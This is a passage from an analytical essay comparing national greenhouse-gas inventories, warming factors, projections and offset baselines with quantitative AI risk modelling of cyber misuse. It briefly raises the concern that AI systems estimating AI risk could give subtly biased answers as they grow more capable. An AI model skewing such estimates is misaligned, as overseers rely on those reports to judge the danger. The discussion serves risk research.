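Thirty tonnes of SF6 is equivalent to about 700,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, or around 0.1 percent of Germany's emissions. A reviewer who followed Pulles's rule for national totals would have ignored an amount this small, and correcting the breakdown would barely change the total. But the breakdown determines what a government can do about the emissions. The authorities can make a factory repair its leaks, but they can't find the windows because nobody labelled them.

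### Nine billion tonnes of disagreement about land

The largest gap between national reports and outside estimates is in the land sector. The forest removals in national inventories add up to much more carbon dioxide than carbon-cycle models estimate. *Differences in anthropogenic greenhouse gas emissions estimates explained* (Lamb, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) puts the gap at about 8.9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, averaged over the ten years to 2023, which is more than the United States emits from all sources.

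Both estimates can be right because they define human-caused carbon uptake differently. Forests absorb carbon partly because people plant them or let them grow back after logging. They also grow faster because human emissions have raised the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, and nitrogen pollution fertilises them. A forester who measures tree trunks can record the growth but not its cause, so compilers count everything on managed land as human-caused. Most Annex I countries classify all their forests as managed. The scientists use bookkeeping models to count only the results of direct actions such as clearing, harvesting and regrowth, and they treat the extra growth as the land's natural response.

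Suppose a country's managed forest takes up 100 units of carbon dioxide a year, 30 because the trees are growing back after logging and 70 because the air has changed. Its power stations and cars emit 100 units. The country has reached net zero according to its inventory, but has net emissions of 70 units under the scientists' definition. Both calculations are correct, but judging the inventory against a global emissions pathway that uses the scientists' definition would count the 70 units twice, once as the country's own removal and once as part of the natural sink that the pathway already assumes.

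To compare the two, researchers translate one definition into the other. They estimate the indirect uptake with vegetation models and add the part on land that countries treat as managed forest to the bookkeeping result. In the example, they would add the 70 units to the scientists' 30. They have to approximate where the managed forest is. The IPCC's outlines for its next assessment say that estimates and scenarios for land will need to consider alignment with the inventories' definitions.

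Translation can't remove ordinary errors. The swings between source and sink that Pulles found for 2008 occurred within the inventories, so a difference from the bookkeeping models can't explain them. The Climate Policy Lab (2023) cites a finding that Malaysia overstated the net effect of its forest sink by as much as four times in one of its reports. Cases like this should be easier to spot once researchers allow for differences in definition.

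The early 1990s dispute over who owns the natural sinks has also returned as a technical question about accounting. Inventories count everything on managed land, so each country gets credit for the carbon its own forests there absorb, including through growth caused by other countries' emissions. This rule benefits countries with large forests much more than crowded countries with few trees.

### What the totals leave out

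Some emissions are missing from national totals by agreement. Yona, a law professor, distinguishes in *Emissions Omissions* between emissions that a government reports and those for which it is accountable. The best-known example is fuel for international flights and shipping, which countries report but no country's target has to cover. Other omissions are less familiar:

| Emission or removal | Size, billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year | Treatment in inventories |
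|---|---|---|
| Chlorofluorocarbons and related gases that damage the ozone layer | 1.5 | Outside the tables, because the 1987 Montreal Protocol covers them |
| Methane from wetlands and fresh water that human activity indirectly causes | 2.4 | Almost entirely missing |
| Carbon dioxide that cement slowly absorbs from the air | −0.8 | No IPCC method yet |

The sizes come from Lamb and colleagues, who warn that the methane figure is based on few studies. The cement row refers to carbon dioxide that cement absorbs, and omitting it makes emissions look too high. Sweden has voluntarily reported an estimate of this uptake since 2020, without counting it in its total, and the United Kingdom has published a method. The IPCC is expected to begin work on guidance.

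Wildfires are the most contested case. The Paris rules let a country list emissions from natural disturbances on managed land separately and leave them out of its total, along with the carbon the forest later absorbs as it regrows. Australia and Canada have done this so far, but Portugal included emissions from its severe 2017 fires. An employee of the Canadian Forest Service told Yona that fires could release 250 to 300 million tonnes in a year, adding 40 or 50 percent to Canada's emissions, and that counting them was "not politically feasible".

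The official reason for leaving out emissions from fires is that forests grow back and reabsorb what the fires released, so the two cancel out over some decades. This would hold if fires stayed as frequent and severe as in the past, but Lamb and colleagues note that in many places they are getting worse, which leaves landscapes that store less carbon.

Yona compares governments to a smoker who promises to quit but records only the cigarettes he bought himself. She says that scientific estimates of global emissions are at least 30 percent higher than what governments account for. Lamb and colleagues' figures suggest that land accounts for most of a gap that size. Their narrowest global total, which follows the conventions of national reporting, is 44.4 billion tonnes a year. Their widest is 56.4 billion, which is 27 percent higher, and disagreement over forests accounts for 8.9 billion tonnes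 of the difference, or about three-quarters. Yona could fairly reply that governments chose the definition of managed land, and that a choice that makes their emissions look smaller deserves suspicion.

### How a measurement becomes a correction

In the United Kingdom, atmospheric measurements have led to changes in the inventory. The measurements differed from the official estimate for HFC-134a, a refrigerant in car air conditioners. According to Henne and colleagues, this discrepancy prompted expert reviews. Compilers revised assumptions such as how often the systems need refilling, and eventually adopted a new model.

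Refrigerants and SF6 are well suited to this kind of check. They have no significant natural sources, so an unusual reading points to a product or a factory. SF6 also stays in the air for around a thousand years. The wind carried it from Heilbronn to instruments that Solvay did not control. Scientists could convert the readings to a common scale, and a second team could test the result with another model. The researchers didn't need the company's permission or records. Methane is less suited because it also comes from swamps and lakes. In the land sector, instruments can measure how much carbon a forest absorbs, but these measurements can't determine who should get the credit.

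To check one another's AI risk estimates, states would need a similar quantity that outsiders can measure even if the government concerned doesn't cooperate.

The German case also suggests that measurement is not enough. According to *Klimaschädliches Gas jahrelang entwichen*, Obermaier and Stahl's report for the broadcaster ZDF, the environment ministry of Baden-Württemberg, where the plant stands, heard in June 2023 that Solvay might be the source. In November 2025 the ministry still said it could not trace the gas to a single plant. After ZDF and the magazine *Der Spiegel* published the story, it conceded that Solvay was the only possible source.

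The minister, Thekla Walker, said that accusing the company without legally sound proof could have exposed the state to claims for damages, and that it had taken a long time to find an institute able to measure the gas on site. She admitted that the state should have moved faster. Solvay, which had gone to court against stricter conditions, agreed in December to a five-month trial to find leaks and reduce emissions. Prosecutors in Stuttgart opened an investigation against unknown persons. In September 2026 the campaign group Umweltinstitut München reported that the state had acted but the leaks were not yet fully closed (Spiegelsberger (2026), in *Nach Protest gegen Solvay*).

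## Where the climate system already relies on forecasts

Instruments could trace the gas from Heilbronn because it had already escaped. The climate treaties also use numbers that no instrument can check, because they describe the future or what would have happened under other policies. Inventory compilers convert methane into carbon dioxide equivalent using a factor that depends on how both gases will behave over the next century. Governments publish projections of their own emissions, and some countries and companies earn credit for emitting less than a forecast.

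### A tonne of methane, counted as carbon dioxide

To add methane to carbon dioxide, compilers multiply it by its global warming potential (GWP). This is the heat that a tonne of the gas traps over a chosen number of years, divided by the heat that a tonne of carbon dioxide traps over the same years. For a gas x and a period of H years,

GWP = ∫₀ᴴ aₓ cₓ(t) dt ÷ ∫₀ᴴ aᵣ cᵣ(t) dt

where a is the heat that a tonne traps each year while it is in the air, c(t) is the share of the tonne still there after t years, and r stands for carbon dioxide.

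By the figures in the IPCC's 2013 assessment, a tonne of methane in the air traps about 120 times as much heat as a tonne of carbon dioxide, including side effects such as the ozone it helps to form. But methane breaks down quickly. Over a century, a tonne of it traps as much heat as if it had stayed whole for 12.4 years and then vanished. Carbon dioxide leaves the air slowly and incompletely, so over a century a tonne of it counts as if it had stayed whole for 52.4 years. The two 100-year totals give

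120 × 12.4 ÷ 52.4 ≈ 28.

Over 20 years, the equivalent figures are 9.9 years for methane and 14.2 for carbon dioxide, and the factor rises to 84.

Nobody can measure how much of this year's carbon dioxide will still be in the air a century from now. The IPCC calculates it from models of the oceans and vegetation, assuming the atmosphere otherwise stays as it is. As scientists revised their estimates, methane's 100-year global warming potential rose from 21 in the 1995 assessment to 25 in 2007 and 28 in 2013.

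Better models can't settle how many years to count. The IPCC published factors for several periods, and at Kyoto in 1997 governments chose 100 years. A country that emits 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 2 million tonnes of methane then has a different total, in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, under each factor:

| Methane factor | National total | Methane's share, % | Fall in the total if carbon dioxide drops by a fifth, % |
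|---|---|---|---|
| 21 (100 years, 1995 assessment) | 142 | 30 | 14.1 |
| 25 (100 years, 2007 assessment) | 150 | 33 | 13.3 |
| 28 (100 years, 2013 assessment) | 156 | 36 | 12.8 |
| 84 (20 years, 2013 assessment) | 268 | 63 | 7.5 |

The last column shows a limit to the earlier point that a constant error in a country's method leaves its percentage cut unchanged. The point holds for each gas alone, but a new factor changes the weight of one gas against another. The period also affects comparisons between countries. A neighbour that emits 150 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 0.2 million of methane has almost the same total as this country at a factor of 28. At a factor of 84, the neighbour's total is 167 million tonnes and this country's is 268 million.

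Herman summarises the case for comparing the warming from greenhouse gases over 20 years instead of 100. Most countries that promise net-zero emissions have set a date of 2050 or 2060, so a century looks too far ahead, and the longer period understates how strongly methane warms the planet in the next few decades. The case for 100 years is that carbon dioxide accumulates. A government might put off closing its coal plants if the 20-year measure gave it three times as much credit for each tonne of methane it cut, and the plants' carbon dioxide would still be warming the planet long after the methane had gone.

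Other researchers want to stop converting each tonne of methane into a fixed amount of carbon dioxide. A herd of constant size mostly replaces methane that is breaking down, so it adds little further warming, whereas constant emissions of carbon dioxide keep adding warming. These researchers would therefore mainly count changes in a country's methane emissions. This reflects the effect on temperature better, but a country like New Zealand, with large established herds, would report very little, while a poor country building up its first herds would report a great deal. The dispute over natural sinks in the early 1990s was also about how much of their advantage past emitters should keep.

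Governments have agreed on a convention, although this argument remains unsettled. The Paris rules, in UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties*, require every country to use the 100-year factors from the 2013 assessment until the parties jointly agree on later ones. A country may also publish a supplementary total using another measure if it states the values it used. Governments that prefer another period can therefore make their case while still reporting on the common basis.

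Before these rules took effect, countries took their factors from different assessments. Among those that used a 100-year period in their latest submissions, Herman reports, 47 percent used the factors from the 2013 assessment, 26 percent those from 2007 and 25 percent those from 1995. Independent analysts switched too. According to Climate Action Tracker's *Australia*, the group, which rates countries' climate policies, used the 1995 factors until December 2018 and the 2007 factors until June 2025, and has used the 2013 factors since then. Anyone comparing the group's old and new assessments has to convert them first, but this is easy because inventories list each gas in tonnes before adding the gases together.

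### Projecting a country's own emissions

Developed countries must also include projections of their future emissions in their transparency reports. Developing countries must do the same unless they lack the capacity, in which case the rules only encourage it. The only required scenario, "with measures", includes the policies that a government has already adopted or carried out. Governments may add a scenario "with additional measures", which also includes planned policies, and one "without measures", which leaves out all policies after a chosen starting year.

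The invented country that emits 100 million tonnes might project 115 million for 2040 without measures, 85 million with measures and 70 million with additional measures. It would be claiming that its existing policies will cut emissions by 30 million tonnes a year and its planned ones by another 15 million. Nobody will be able to observe the 115 million, but in 2042 anyone will be able to compare the 85 million with the inventory for 2040.

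Projections must run at least 15 years beyond the next year ending in zero or five, so those in the reports due at the end of 2028 must reach 2045. Governments must report them by sector and by gas, with and without the land sector, next to the actual figures for past years. Moosmann's training slides on the reporting tables show one table for each of the three scenarios, one for indicators such as emissions per unit of output, and one for assumptions about population, economic growth and energy prices.

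The wording is weaker on what an outsider would most need to know. Governments "should" describe their models and main assumptions, any changes in method since the last report, and how much the result changes with the assumptions, but they are not obliged to. If a country does not disclose its assumed growth rate, reviewers can only encourage it to do so.

According to the UNFCCC text, projections indicate how policies affect future trends, but nobody may use them to assess a country's progress towards its pledge "unless the Party has identified a reported projection as its baseline". Without such a baseline, reviewers judge progress from inventories and other indicators of what has already happened.

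Kyoto's compliance committee had allowed projections a little more influence. Its advisory branch, which was responsible for warning governments early if they seemed likely to miss their commitments, agreed to consider what reviewers had observed about countries' projections to 2020 (UNFCCC, 2012). A worrying forecast could therefore lead to advice, but a penalty required the inventory.

Outside analysts can compare countries' projected emissions with their pledges, which the reviewers may not do. NewClimate Institute's *Progress of major emitters towards climate targets* (2025) makes this comparison for the 2030 pledges of 25 countries. It lists nine as off track, including Brazil, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom, because even its lowest projections of their emissions under current policies were above their targets.

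### How official projections turned out

The European Union offers a useful test, because its members had to publish projections for 2010 several times before the year was over. The European Environment Agency's *Projections in hindsight* (2015) compares the "with measures" projections with the emissions that countries later reported for 2010. These figures show by how many percent a projection was too high:

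| Country | Published 2005 | Published 2007 | Published 2009 | Published 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | none | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Denmark | 18 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Spain | none | 27 | 15 | 0 |
| Romania | none | 66 | 58 | 63 |
| United Kingdom | −1 | 3 | −1 | −4 |
| All that reported | 5.5 | 10.2 | 6.7 | 1.7 |

The average rose in 2007 mainly because Bulgaria, France, Romania and Spain reported for the first time that year, and all four had projections well above the outcome. The first projection was too high in all but a few of the 27 countries.

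Governments compiled the last round of projections during 2010, the year they were forecasting, and Romania still missed by 63 percent. The agency traced part of that error to an estimate of national income that was 17 percent too high. For Lithuania, Portugal and Romania, both the 2009 and 2011 projections missed by more than the uncertainty of the country's own inventory, which the agency took as a sign of serious weaknesses in how these countries made their projections.

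The recession of 2008 and 2009 explains much of the general overestimate, since factories and lorries burned less fuel than expected. Because the comparison covers only one target year, just after a financial crisis, it can't show whether governments usually overestimate. Some of the gap may also come from recalculated inventories, because the agency used the 2010 figures that countries submitted in 2014.

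Governments had disclosed too little about their assumptions for the agency to tell how much of each error came from the economy and how much from policies that worked better or worse than expected. In 2005 only 13 of the 25 members sent a projection, and over the four rounds the agency received 83 of the 106 it expected. Most of the disclosure needed to separate the two sources of error is still optional under the Paris rules. Governments will review those rules by 2028, and C2ES's *Assessing the Mandate for MPG Review* (2026) examines how they can update them without reopening sensitive parts of the negotiation.

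The same study contains a clearer sign of forecasts made to suit a target. EU members also had to project their emissions of four air pollutants, including sulphur dioxide, and each member had a legal ceiling for each pollutant in 2010. In some years a third of members entered the ceiling as their projection, which breaches the guidance for projections and gave the European Commission no warning. For sulphur dioxide, Denmark, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania and Portugal each had at least one projection that missed the outcome by more than 200 percent.

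Australia's projections have been more informative, though they are difficult to interpret. The government's projected cut in 2030 emissions from 2005 levels rose from 40 percent in its 2022 projection to 42 percent in 2023 and 42.6 percent in 2024, against a target of 43 percent, according to pv magazine Australia's *Australia on track to meet 2030 43% emission's reduction target* (2024). Climate Action Tracker says that such downward revisions in projected emissions have typically come from changed assumptions, not stronger policies. It also notes that the latest projection assumes the country will meet its goal of 82 percent renewable electricity. The projection is therefore a weak test of whether the country will meet that goal.

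But in November 2025 the same government published an embarrassing projection. AFP's *Australia projected to miss 2035 emissions target* (2025) reports that current policies would cut emissions by 48 percent by 2035, when the government had promised 62 to 70 percent two months earlier. The climate minister told parliament that the target was "not yet being achieved". A government can be this candid when the forecast has no legal consequence and there are ten years left to act. Projections are probably more honest because they don't decide whether a country has kept its pledge.

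### When the forecast is the yardstick

A country may pledge to cut its emissions below a projected baseline, usually what it would emit without new climate policies ("business as usual"). The exception in the Paris rules covers such pledges. A higher baseline makes the pledge easier to meet, and the government making the pledge also sets the baseline.

In 2015 Türkiye projected that its emissions would reach 1,175 million tonnes in 2030 and promised to stay 21 percent below that, at 929 million. *A unified modelling framework for projecting sectoral greenhouse gas emissions*, by Vashold and Crespo Cuaresma, puts the country's 2018 emissions at about 600 million tonnes. Türkiye could therefore have kept its promise while increasing its emissions by about half from the 2018 level. It later promised to stay 41 percent below the same projection, at about 695 million tonnes, which was still above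 the 2018 level.

Vashold and Crespo Cuaresma built a single statistical model for 173 economies as a benchmark for such baselines. It treats each sector's emissions as population times income per person times emissions per unit of income, and extends past trends to 2050. The official baselines of Indonesia, Iran and Türkiye were all more than 50 percent above the model's median for 2030. On these results, all three could outperform their pledges without substantial changes in policy.

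This compares one forecast with another, and the paper does not present its own as the likeliest future. Its forecast leaves out the land sector and takes population and income from one standard scenario, so it understates the uncertainty. Governments of fast-growing countries can also argue that past trends are a poor guide to an economy that is still industrialising. But a shared model applies the same assumptions to every country, so a baseline 50 percent above the model's needs an explanation.

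The Paris rules require governments to describe how they constructed a baseline only "to the extent possible", so reviewers cannot demand a description. Reviewers also may not judge the baseline itself, because it is part of the description of the pledge. They may check whether a projection covers every gas and whether the tables are complete. The official reviewers therefore have to accept a projection once a country's success in meeting its pledge depends on it, although anyone may doubt a projection that is only informative.

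### Credit for forests

Forest accounting uses baselines because a forest's carbon uptake depends on its age. A forest planted in the 1950s absorbs a lot of carbon while it grows and much less once it matures. If countries compared today's uptake with that of 1990, they would gain or lose credit according to the age of their trees. For the Kyoto Protocol's second period, 2013 to 2020, governments agreed that each country with a target would compare the uptake of its managed forests with a reference level. Most countries used a projection of what their forests would absorb under policies adopted by the end of 2009.

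A hypothetical country expects more logging and projects that its forests will absorb 20 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. If logging doesn't increase and the forests absorb 26 million tonnes, the country receives 6 million tonnes of credit a year because it overestimated future logging. Environmental groups called this a logging loophole, because several European governments had projected larger harvests than in earlier years.

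Governments limited the problem in several ways. In 2011 teams of experts assessed the proposed levels, asked how countries had arrived at them and checked them against the inventories. Governments also capped the yearly credit at 3.5 percent of a country's base-year emissions. If the invented country had emitted 100 million tonnes in its base year, it would receive credit for 3.5 million tonnes instead of 6 million.

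Countries also had to make technical corrections. If a new survey shows that trees have always grown faster than estimated, and adds 5 million tonnes of uptake to every year, the country must add the same amount to its reference level. Otherwise it would earn credit for a better survey. This extends the rule for recalculating past emissions to a forecast. The correction removes differences in data and method, but it doesn't change the assumed harvest, which was the part a government could exaggerate.

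The European Union's own forest rules for the years after 2020 required members to project their forests as if foresters would keep managing them as they had between 2000 and 2009, regardless of government plans. The projection still allows for ageing trees, but a government can no longer raise it by announcing a bigger timber industry.

Developing countries can receive payments for slowing forest loss, under a United Nations scheme known as REDD+. They too propose a reference level, and two experts assess it, one from a developed country and one from a developing one. The experts may question the data and methods, but they must not judge the domestic policies behind the reference level. Many countries revised their reference levels after these exchanges.

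A historical average leaves less room for invention than a projection does, but the choice of years matters. Brazil measured its results for 2011 to 2015 against average clearing in the Amazon from 1996 to 2010. That average was about 16,600 square kilometres a year and included the 2004 peak of nearly 28,000. In 2014 Brazil cleared about 5,000, so clearing could have tripled and Brazil would still have qualified for payment. Brazilian policy had achieved most of the fall before 2011. In 2019 the Green Climate Fund, which channels money from rich countries, agreed to pay Brazil 96.5 million dollars for results in 2014 and 2015. Clearing rose above 10,000 square kilometres, also in 2019.

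Countries that have never cleared much forest have the opposite problem, because they have little room to improve on a historical average. Norway agreed in 2009 to pay Guyana for protecting its forests. In 2011 the two governments revised the terms and set the reference rate of deforestation at 0.275 percent a year, halfway between Guyana's own 0.03 percent and an average of 0.52 percent for developing countries. Guyana could have cleared several times as much forest as before and still stayed below that rate. The revised terms therefore reduced the payments once clearing passed 0.056 percent and ended them at 0.1 percent. In effect, the reference rate was used to calculate the payment, while a separate number, closer to Guyana's past rate, limited clearing.

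### Offsets

Companies and governments can also pay for a project elsewhere and count the emissions it avoids against their own. The project earns credits for the difference between its emissions and a baseline, which is an estimate of what emissions would have been without the project. A high baseline gives the seller more credits to sell and lowers the price for the buyer, so the buyer has less reason to check it than in an ordinary sale. The people harmed by an inflated baseline are not party to the sale. The project's developer usually pays the auditors who approve the baseline.

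One of the largest groups of credits under Kyoto came from factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22. The process also produces a waste gas, HFC-23, which Kyoto's accounts treated as 11,700 times as strong as carbon dioxide. Factories in developing countries could earn credits for burning this gas instead of releasing it. At first they could claim credits for up to 30 kilograms of it per tonne of refrigerant, or 351 credits. At 10 euros a credit, that came to 3,510 euros, usually more than the refrigerant itself brought in, while burning the gas cost very little.

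In a 2011 study of the factories' records, Lambert Schneider found that two had produced less of the waste gas when they couldn't earn credits for it. The United Nations board in charge of the scheme lowered the limit to 10 kilograms that year, and from 2013 the European Union refused to accept the credits. Burning the gas did help the climate, but the factories had inflated the baseline by producing more of it than they needed to.

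Forest projects leave more to judgement. In an invented example, a project protects 100,000 hectares, each holding 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The developer forecasts that without the project, loggers and farmers would clear 2 percent a year, or 2,000 hectares. They clear 500 hectares in a year, so the project earns credit for 1,500 hectares, or 600,000 tonnes. If similar forest without a project lost 0.6 percent that year, equivalent to 600 hectares here, the project saved only 100 hectares, or 40,000 tonnes.

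Thales West and colleagues made this comparison for 26 projects in six countries in a 2023 study in *Science*. For each project, they combined unprotected areas whose earlier clearing had followed the same path, and used them to estimate how much clearing would have happened without the project. Most projects had not significantly reduced clearing. Eighteen had published enough information to calculate credits. These projects expected to generate 89 million credits by 2020, and the researchers judged that about 6 percent of those credits represented real reductions.

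In a rebuttal, Edward Mitchard and colleagues objected that the comparison areas were poorly matched and that the satellite data missed some clearing. Their criticism matters because the comparison areas are also an estimate of something that did not happen. But researchers choose these areas afterwards, from clearing that satellites have recorded, and the researchers earn nothing from a high result.

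In 2024 Benedict Probst and colleagues pooled 14 studies of more than 2,000 offset projects, which had received nearly a billion credits, and estimated that less than 16 percent of the credits represented real reductions. Their estimate for avoided deforestation was 25 percent, well above West's figure, which shows how much the result depends on the method. The share was 68 percent for the factories that burned HFC-23 and 11 percent for projects that distributed cleaner cooking stoves.

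The factories did best, despite their extra waste, probably because their baseline required less guesswork. Most of them would have kept releasing the gas without the payments. Forecasting how much wood a village would have burned without a new stove, or how much forest a farmer would have cleared, requires more guesswork.

### Taking the forecast away from the claimant

Offset schemes have begun to change who sets the baseline. In 2023 Verra, which has registered most of the world's forest credits, introduced a method under which it has expected clearing estimated for a whole region and allocates a share to each project. Developers used to pick their own comparison area. For the new credit market under the Paris Agreement, governments decided that baselines must be below business as usual. This builds in a margin for error, similar to the safety factor that Kyoto's reviewers added to their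 own estimates.

These remedies are based on the idea that the incentive causes the problem, and the record mostly supports that. Official projections that earned no credit were often badly wrong, but their errors had more to do with the economy than with any obvious interest. Baselines that earned money or made a pledge easier to meet were repeatedly too high, though researchers may have looked hardest where they already suspected a problem. Governments avoided this problem with the warming factor by agreeing on it jointly, in advance, and applying it to every country, so none of them can adjust it to improve its own total.

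An AI risk estimate would depend on the period chosen, as the warming factor does, and states could settle the period by a similar decision. If states rewarded one another for reducing the risk, they would face the same problem with baselines, because a government that claimed to have halved the risk would have to state what it would otherwise have been.

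## How an AI risk estimate differs from an emissions total

A government would need a way to quantify AI risk before it could claim to have halved it. SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, has published one of the most detailed methods. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains the steps, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies them to people who use AI to break into computers. Much of the approach comes from nuclear power, where engineers since the 1970s have estimated the chance of a reactor accident by splitting it into smaller events that they know more about.

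### Building the estimate

The analysts first choose a definition of harm. The cyber study counts economic damage in dollars a year, whereas a Californian law on advanced AI focuses on events that cause more than 50 deaths or more than 1 billion dollars of damage.

Next they list scenarios, each with a kind of attacker, a kind of target and a method. Their categories allow 560 combinations, most of which they discard as unrealistic, rare or repetitive. The cyber study keeps nine, from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to a state's spies stealing secrets. For each scenario the analysts estimate four quantities:

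expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

An attacker has to get through several stages, so the probability of success is itself a product of the probabilities of getting through each one. In an invented example, 20 gangs each attack 30 small firms a year, for 600 attempts. A gang gets into the firm's network in 20 percent of attempts, spreads through it in half of those, and locks up the files in 60 percent of the cases that remain. So 6 percent of attempts succeed, or 36 a year. If each successful attack does 2 million dollars of damage, the yearly total is 72 million dollars.

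These figures describe a world without AI. The analysts take them from crime statistics, published cases and the advice of security specialists. To test whether the specialists gave careful advice, the analysts sent one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified, along with the supporting reasons. He objected to all three.

They then estimate how AI changes each number, mostly using benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing AI systems. The cyber study uses Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws.

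A benchmark score doesn't give the probability that a gang will succeed. To estimate that probability from the score, the analysts use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting numbers from specialists where data are missing. They show each expert a task and ask how likely a gang would be to get through a given stage with an AI system that can reliably do that task but nothing harder. The expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between those two values. The experts then discuss their answers and answer again.

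In the invented example, experts might expect an AI system to attract five more gangs, raise each gang's attempts to 40 a year, and raise the chance of getting in to 30 percent and the chance of spreading to 60 percent. The gangs would then make 1,000 attempts a year, of which 10.8 percent would succeed, causing 216 million dollars in damage, three times the original figure. In the real study, a computer repeats this calculation many times with values drawn from the experts' ranges, as in the Monte Carlo simulation of methane from manure.

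The procedure takes a lot of expert time. SaferAI approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make about 50 estimates in each of two rounds for a single scenario, in which criminals extort money from small firms. For the other eight scenarios, the team instructed a language model (an AI system that produces text) to answer as five different security experts.

The language model also estimated the scenario that the nine people had worked on, so the team could compare their answers. For probabilities, the two sets of answers differed by 6 percent on average. For open-ended quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, the language model's estimates were up to 70 percent lower. As a result, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total damage was sometimes more than ten times the language model's. The human experts were also inconsistent.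 One estimated that a quantity would be a third as large with AI as without it, and another gave the same answer for every task from the easiest to the hardest.

Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 specialists. It raises the further concern that AI systems would be estimating how dangerous AI systems are. As the systems become more capable, their answers could become biased, and the bias would be hard to detect where there is little outside data to check the answers against.

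The language model estimated that the best AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two. The team attributes the reductions partly to the language model, which often gave narrower ranges than the original ones and so left out the most damaging outcomes. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

### The two calculations side by side

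An inventory compiler would recognise the formula, since it also multiplies the amount of an activity by its average effect. Each part of an inventory has a rough counterpart:

| Inventory | AI risk estimate | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Activity data, such as tonnes of coal | Attackers and attempts per year | Attackers don't report what they do |
| Emission factor | Probability of success, times damage per success | Depends on how well the victims defend themselves |
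| Default factor | Rate without AI, or the probability that experts attach to a test result | No record of past catastrophes to average |
| Completeness, judged against the IPCC's list of sources | Completeness of the list of scenarios | Nobody has a full list |
| Key categories | Scenarios and stages that contribute most | Their share of the whole risk is unknown |
| Higher tier | More and finer stages | May make the estimate worse |

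AI risk estimates and emissions totals are most alike in their activity data. Security companies and police forces count some attacks, much as governments count cattle. But victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, and attackers publish little about their failures. Fuel sellers have a reason to count every tonne, but nobody has a similar reason to record failed attacks.

The default factors differ more. When Liu and colleagues doubted the IPCC's default for Chinese coal, they could measure the coal's carbon content, whereas a state that doubted an expert's estimate of 30 percent could ask another expert. According to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), analysts rely on experts because there are few precedents, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses expert elicitation to estimate the risks of power plants. But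 nuclear experts can draw on decades of records of how often pumps and valves fail. AI analysts have something comparable for ordinary cybercrime, but they have no baseline rate "without AI" for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system.

States could still agree in advance on the probability to attach to each test result, as they agreed on default emission factors. This would prevent a government from choosing convenient experts after seeing its results. But if the agreed probabilities were wrong, every country's estimate would be wrong in the same direction. The probabilities would also need frequent replacement, because a benchmark can't distinguish between the best AI systems once they all solve every task in it.

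A higher, more detailed tier may not make an AI risk estimate more accurate. The detailed American model of cropland soils narrowed the uncertainty range because compilers had measurements to put into it. But an expert estimating whether a spy agency will get into a network can draw on everything she knows about such agencies. If analysts split the question into six technical steps, she has to imagine one particular route and may forget others. Murray and colleagues therefore stop splitting where it would add more error than it removes. Participants in a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues also warned that extra detail can create a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor.

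### The same formula with softer numbers

If a compiler knows the activity data to within 5 percent and the emission factor to within 10 percent, the emissions are uncertain by

√(5² + 10²) ≈ 11 percent.

The top of that range is only about 1.25 times the bottom.

Suppose a catastrophe requires three stages in the same year. Someone gets past a dangerous AI system's safeguards, uses the system to attempt an attack, and the attack succeeds. Suppose experts' best guess for the probability of each stage, given the one before, is 10 percent, with a tenfold range from about 3 to 32 percent. Multiplying the best guesses gives a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000.

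Percentages don't work for errors this large, but the same square-root rule applies on a logarithmic scale, where a tenfold range has a width of 1. If the three errors are independent, the combined width is

√(1² + 1² + 1²) ≈ 1.73, and 10 to the power of 1.73 is about 54.

The top of the combined range is therefore 54 times the bottom. The yearly probability could be anywhere from about 1 in 7,400 to 1 in 136.

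Two governments could agree on the stages, the formula and a risk ceiling of 1 in 1,000, and then report risks of 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 200, both in good faith. Using a common formula would show that they had multiplied the same quantities, but their results would still differ because their inputs do. If research narrowed the estimate for each stage to a threefold range, the combined range would shrink to about sevenfold.

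Inventories also contain uncertain numbers, such as the IPCC's default for nitrous oxide from fertilised fields, which has a tenfold range too. But compilers add those emissions to much better known ones from coal and cars, so in most countries the error has a limited effect on the total. The catastrophe estimate is the product of several numbers, all of them uncertain.

One response is to report results less precisely. Murray and colleagues describe other researchers' method of sorting likelihoods into wide bands. These bands would reflect the uncertainty better than a figure with two decimal places, but a 54-fold range would still span two or three tenfold bands.

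Jackson and colleagues suggest running several models with different assumptions, as weather forecasters do. Even if the models produce different totals, they may all estimate that one safeguard reduces the risk more than another. The percentage cuts agreed at Kyoto were similarly usable despite errors in the totals, because a country's errors stayed roughly constant from year to year. In the cyber study, experts disagreed more about quantities such as the number of gangs when the AI system was more capable, so a trend over several years would be harder to trust than a comparison of two safeguards in the same year.

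Better inputs would narrow the range, but they would not remove some other differences between an AI risk estimate and an emissions total.

### No yearly outcome

A country's emissions have already occurred when its compilers estimate them, and for some gases scientists can check the figure against measurements of the air. For many other risks, forecasters can compare their forecasts with what later happens. Jackson and colleagues give the example of flood models, which insurers can compare with flood records. There is no such record of AI catastrophes, and little documentation of near misses.

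Years without a catastrophe provide very little evidence about which risk estimate is right. Suppose one group puts the yearly probability of a catastrophe at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 1,000, and an observer considers both equally credible. After ten years without a catastrophe, the observer should put the chance that the second group is right at 52 percent, up from 50. If the risk stayed constant, it would take about 330 such years to favour the second group by 20 to 1.

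Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years at least sets an upper limit on how frequent they can be. The limit is loose, because thirty years without an attack would rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only a yearly probability above about 10 percent. The evidence also comes from a period when attackers did not have today's AI systems.

### Scenarios that nobody has listed

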